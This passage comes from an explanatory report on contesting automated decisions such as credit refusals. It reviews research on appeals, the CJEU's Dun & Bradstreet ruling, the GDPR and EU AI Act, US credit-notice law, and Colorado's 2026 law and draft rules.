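These figures can't show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so weak claims rarely reach a court. One researcher did all the coding, and he counted a case as having some evidence if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. The comparison for detailed explanations without evidence rests on only four disputes. The failures are more informative, because they show that evidence doesn't help if the forum can't act on it. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full evidence about the algorithms and still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

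### What affected people think of appeals

Most studies with affected people measure whether a process seems fair, and few test whether it corrects mistakes. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises researchers for measuring how explanations affect perceived fairness without considering the right to contest. Yurrita argues that people also need to know why an institution built and adopted the system.

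*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people rated a procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision. There was no evidence that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer. In a 2023 study of explanations, oversight and appeals, Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and their co-authors found that people wanted more information but could be given too much to understand. They wanted human involvement but also quick decisions.

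Organisations tend to put more faith in human review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a public consultation on AI. Most respondents thought that people should be able to challenge an AI decision in the same way as a human decision, and emphasised review by a person. A second reviewer helps the loan applicant only if something has changed, because someone who sees the same €24,000 and the same recommendation will probably refuse her again.

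Perceived fairness is as poor a guide as satisfaction, since a bank might score well by offering an appeal form and then rejecting every appeal. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) also use perceived fairness as their outcome measure when they compare arrangements of decision-makers in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Yurrita Semperena acknowledges in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, that little is known about whether features meant to help people contest decisions empower them.

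Asking people what they need is useful for designing an appeal. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. People wanted help making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. An explanation mainly helps them make sense of the decision.

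### Which appeals succeed?

*AppealMod* (2023), a field experiment in content moderation, followed 880 appeals to online moderators, who granted 90 of them. About half of the users had to complete an extra process before their appeal could go ahead, while the rest appealed in the ordinary way.

Moderators granted 48 appeals (about 11%) in the ordinary group and 42 (about 9.5%) in the group with the extra process. By a standard calculation, the true effect of the extra process could be between 5.5 percentage points fewer successes and 2.5 points more. The extra process therefore didn't clearly block good appeals, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial drop in successful ones.

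The users who gave up mostly had weaker prospects. The researchers estimated each user's chance of success from the text of their first message. In their statistical model, someone with a 10% chance completed the process about a third of the time, and someone with a 50% chance about two thirds. This is encouraging for an institution that receives more appeals than it can read. But the estimate depends on what people wrote, so it may partly reflect how well they write. An applicant with an error in her file and a poor command of the language could look like a weak case and be among those who drop out.

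The experiment changed the appeal process, not the wording of the original notice, so it can't show whether a better explanation leads to more successful appeals. A bank could test this by randomly choosing which refused applicants receive a letter with their recorded values. If 5% normally appeal, it would need about 2,200 letters of each kind to detect a rise to 7%.

A bank comparing two letters should count corrected records and reversed decisions as well as appeals. A letter showing accurate values might persuade some people not to appeal, which would save them time, while a vague letter might provoke many appeals that fail. The bank should also check a sample of files from people who didn't appeal, to find errors that neither letter helped anyone notice.

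### Advocates and caseworkers as readers

Many people who challenge a decision get help from a welfare adviser, a union or a lawyer. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, argue that research on contesting algorithms no longer reflects how people do it, especially in marginalised communities. Huang and Grote recommend giving people caseworkers who know the law, the subject and the system and could suggest what to test, though they accept that this would be expensive.

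*Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) treats such helpers as the main readers. The researchers worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. They began with the counsellors' information needs, then built and evaluated rough and finished versions of it.

An adviser can use details that would overwhelm a client, such as the model version or the source of each entry. Advisers also see many cases, so they can find problems that no applicant could discover from her own letter. One letter with €24,000 in place of €42,000 points to a typing error, but if ten clients' letters all show no credit history for their years abroad, the adviser has found a gap in the system. Advisers can find such a gap only if the bank prints what it recorded.

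Professional help may also determine whether people get any evidence. In Stewart's collection, government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups had obtained evidence in all 85 of their finished cases. They can choose strong cases and afford to pursue them, so their record is a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant could achieve with an adviser's help. But an adviser would at least know to ask the bank which income figure it had used.

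## Do current laws require explanations that support an appeal?

None of the laws below requires a bank to give a refused applicant everything she needs for an appeal: the data it recorded about her, its reasons, what would have changed the result, and access to someone who can reverse it. European data protection law covers most of this, but she has to ask, and her strongest rights apply only if a machine made the decision alone. US lenders must give reasons but don't have to hear an appeal. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 adds a human review.

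### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the check. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more.

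In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling was final, but she got nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its duty. CK challenged that decision, and a second court had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

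- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 counted the same).

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the company had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law entitled her to enough information to verify an explanation.

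### Why the formula was not an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right's main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it, so the explanation has to be concise, easy to understand and in plain language. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

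The Court rejected the formula as a sufficient explanation, but a formula can still be useful evidence. If a bank used a simple points system, an applicant who had the formula and her recorded values could recalculate her score. If the model had millions of parameters, she could not use the formula herself, but an expert helping her might be able to.

Instead, the explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation is often a weak ground for appeal. The Court treated it as one acceptable form, not a requirement, and the operative part of the judgment, which gives the binding answers, doesn't mention it.

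A separate part of the same GDPR article lets people see their recorded data and check that they are correct. The Court also said that CK could demand the actual credit profile, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it differed from the result the company had given her. An applicant whose income the bank recorded as €24,000 instead of €42,000 could therefore get both the wrong figure and an explanation of how it affected her. But she has to know to ask, and the bank normally has a month to reply.

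The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. CK still can't easily confirm that it is, because the Court didn't grant her the expert's list of other people's scores.

### Who decides what is secret?

The second binding answer concerns trade secrets and other people's data. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal either, it must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice also repeated that protecting secrets cannot justify withholding all information.

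This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. But the applicant has to bring a complaint before anyone independent reviews the secrecy claim, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a phone contract. More than five years after winning a final ruling, CK had to go back to the Vienna court to have the new judgment applied.

### What if a person took part in the decision?

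The GDPR's rights to an explanation and to human intervention cover decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank with a human reviewer could therefore argue that these rights don't apply, even if the reviewer almost never disagrees with the system. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Applicants can see their own data either way. But a reviewer who approves refusals without really checking them could still leave applicants worse off than having no reviewer, because the bank could argue that it doesn't have to explain those refusals.

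California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a similar limit. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

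The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, and it applies even if a person made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't entitle people to see their data or have anyone reconsider the decision.

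Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

Article 14's conditions are sensible, but they set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could plausibly comply while giving its reviewers written rationales that cause them to catch fewer errors. The overseer also usually acts before the refusal letter goes out, and the applicant has no right under Article 14 to contact the overseer.

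Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An applicant may therefore not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

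### US lenders must give reasons, but not explain them

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a machine refused the loan. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score.

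The official commentary on Regulation B says the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also says that giving her more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

If a US bank rejected an applicant after swapping digits in her income, its notice could give "income" as the reason. She wouldn't see the figure the bank used or the one it required. The notice might not mention income at all, since accepted methods for identifying the principal reasons can give different results.

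A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives the applicant access to some of the recorded data when the refusal relied on a credit report. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report, give any credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. This would help someone whose report contains a stranger's court record. It wouldn't reveal an income figure that the lender had mistyped, because the agency doesn't have that figure. Neither law entitles her to a human review or requires the lender to decide again after a correction.

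The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 saying that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that lenders could not simply tick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others.

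The withdrawal did not change the two laws or Regulation B, which makes no exception for algorithms. The commentary still requires lenders that use credit scoring to disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. But applicants and their advisers can no longer cite current guidance from the bureau saying that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving those reasons.

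### Colorado's test for a real review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on transparency. How well it protects people therefore depends heavily on whether they can use what companies tell them.

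The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. A system's output must have played more than a trivial part in the decision and affected the outcome, but a human reviewer doesn't take a decision outside the law. Companies must give notice that they use such a system, which they can do with a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, they must send:

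- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights.

The person can then ask how to obtain and correct their data, and can request "meaningful human review" of the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

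This is a better test than whether a human was involved. An applicant's payslip is primary evidence, so a reviewer who looked at it would find the swapped digits. The hardest condition to enforce is that the reviewer must not default to the output, because a reviewer's agreement with the system doesn't prove that they deferred to it. *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the state and Contestability published, proposes keeping records of what reviewers considered. An investigator could check those records.

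The law also has two large gaps. Companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act's definitions don't include. And the applicant can't sue under the new law if the bank ignores her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

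### The rules that will fill in the details

Colorado's statute requires a description of the system's role but doesn't expressly require the reasons for the decision. The attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), appeared on 11 August and would require companies to state the principal reasons for a decision. A company that couldn't explain those reasons accurately would be breaking the law.

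Some of the draft's requirements would give people much more to work with than a list of factors:

- If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose it and the data behind it. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that their risk score for property damage was 82 out of 100, based on their rental history and credit score.
- If one fact led to automatic refusal, the company would have to name it. In another example, someone seeking help with the costs of buying a home learns that their income was above the programme's limit of $75,000. They could compare the limit with their real income, although the sample letter doesn't print the figure on record.
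- If information was missing, the company would have to list what it needed. An applicant who had built up her credit history abroad would learn that the bank had no record of it, though the bank could wait to accept her foreign statements until she requested a human review.

However, many refused borrowers would not get these details. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice needs to add only the information about the system, its data and the applicant's rights. The applicant would still get the reasons in the federal notice, which can be as short as "income".

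The state revised the draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups there asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says the office will consider all comments received by the close of the hearing before it drafts the final rules.

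### How the laws compare

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | US federal credit law | Colorado statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data shown | On request | No | Credit score and credit report, but not the lender's own records | On request |
| Reasons | On request, if the decision was automated | Main elements, on request | Principal reasons, without how or why they counted | Only the system's role; draft rules add principal reasons |
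| What would have changed the result | Acceptable as an explanation, but not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Route to a human | Yes, if the decision was automated | None for the applicant | None | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Power to reverse | Regulators' guidelines say the reviewer should have it | The overseer can override the system | No reviewer required | The reviewer must have it |

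An applicant in the EU has the best chance of building a full case if her bank made its decision automatically. In Colorado, she would have a clearer right to a reviewer with real authority, but possibly a weaker explanation to support her appeal. None of these laws requires the bank to say what would have changed the result, so she could discover that it used the wrong income figure and still not know whether the error affected the decision.

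### Trade secrets and gaming

The US Chamber of Commerce makes much of the industry's case in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), its response to Colorado's October draft. That draft would treat a person's final score as personal data that they can request. Crenshaw objects that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates.

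One applicant's score reveals very little about a model. To copy the model, a competitor would need many scores and the data behind them. Since 2011, US lenders have had to disclose the credit scores they use when they refuse credit. The argument for secrecy is stronger for source code or a complete formula, but the Court of Justice didn't require companies to disclose either to applicants.

EU and Colorado law differ on who decides what counts as secret. In the EU, the company has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides. In Colorado, the company can withhold a trade secret from the applicant as long as it tells her it is doing so. Colorado's approach is quicker and cheaper, but the applicant can't tell whether the company's claim is justified.

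A related objection is that people who know the rules can game them. If a bank reveals that it requires an income of €30,000, someone who earns €28,000 might claim to earn more. The bank can prevent that by checking payslips. It has more reason to worry about features that people can change without becoming safer borrowers, such as how many unused accounts they hold. Showing an applicant her own recorded income carries little risk of either kind, because she already knows what she earns.

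Gaming is a more serious problem in fraud detection, where fraudsters would learn what to avoid from a published list of warning signs. Colorado's law therefore excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. As a result, a benefits claimant whom a system wrongly flags for fraud might have no right to an explanation or review under this law, even if most of the people the system flags have done nothing wrong.

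### Cost

Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months to comply after Colorado publishes its final rules, and complains that the state hasn't estimated their cost. The request for time is reasonable, since companies may see the final text only shortly before it takes effect. The state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that promise isn't binding.

Some duties cost much more than others. Printing values that a bank already stores costs almost nothing per letter, but human review costs more because it takes staff time. If a bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 5% of them request a review and each review takes half an hour, staff spend 250 hours a year on reviews. If 20% request one, they spend 1,000 hours. A bank could reduce the number of reviews by first correcting simple data errors and rerunning the application.

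Tracing where data came from is probably harder. The October draft would require companies to name every source, including the original source behind a data broker. Crenshaw would prefer to disclose only categories, such as "public records". That would save money, but someone whose file contains another person's court record needs to know which database to contact. Crenshaw's fallback proposal, to name only the source that supplied the company directly, is a better compromise, because the applicant could then ask that source where it got the record.

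The statute requires a human reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider primary evidence, understand the main factors and not default to the system's output. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only the first two and that the draft rules on human review go beyond it. Rules on the other three would at least have a basis in the statute.

Crenshaw also objects, more convincingly, to the October draft's presumption that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate system for independent reasons, so agreement is poor evidence of influence. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A bank would have strong evidence of this if it recorded its reviewers' own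 answers before showing them the AI's.

### Are the demands stricter than those on people?

Human decision-makers often can't say exactly why they reached a decision either. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch may afterwards give a plausible reason and sincerely believe it. If Colorado demands explanations and reviews only from companies that use automated systems, some companies may go back to having staff decide on hunches.

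One reply is that scale justifies stricter demands on AI systems. A loan officer's prejudice affects the applicants that officer sees, while a flaw in a widely used scoring system can affect everyone it scores. A human decision-maker can also answer questions about the decision at an appeal. The scale argument works better for audits of the whole system than for individual refusal letters, because an applicant needs her data and a fair hearing whether a person or a system refused her.

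US credit law requires lenders to give the same reasons whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, so a double standard isn't necessary. Lawmakers could likewise extend access to recorded data and a right of review to both kinds of decision. A loan officer working by hand from the wrong income figure of €24,000 might well have refused the same applicant, and she would still have needed to see that figure to prove the error.
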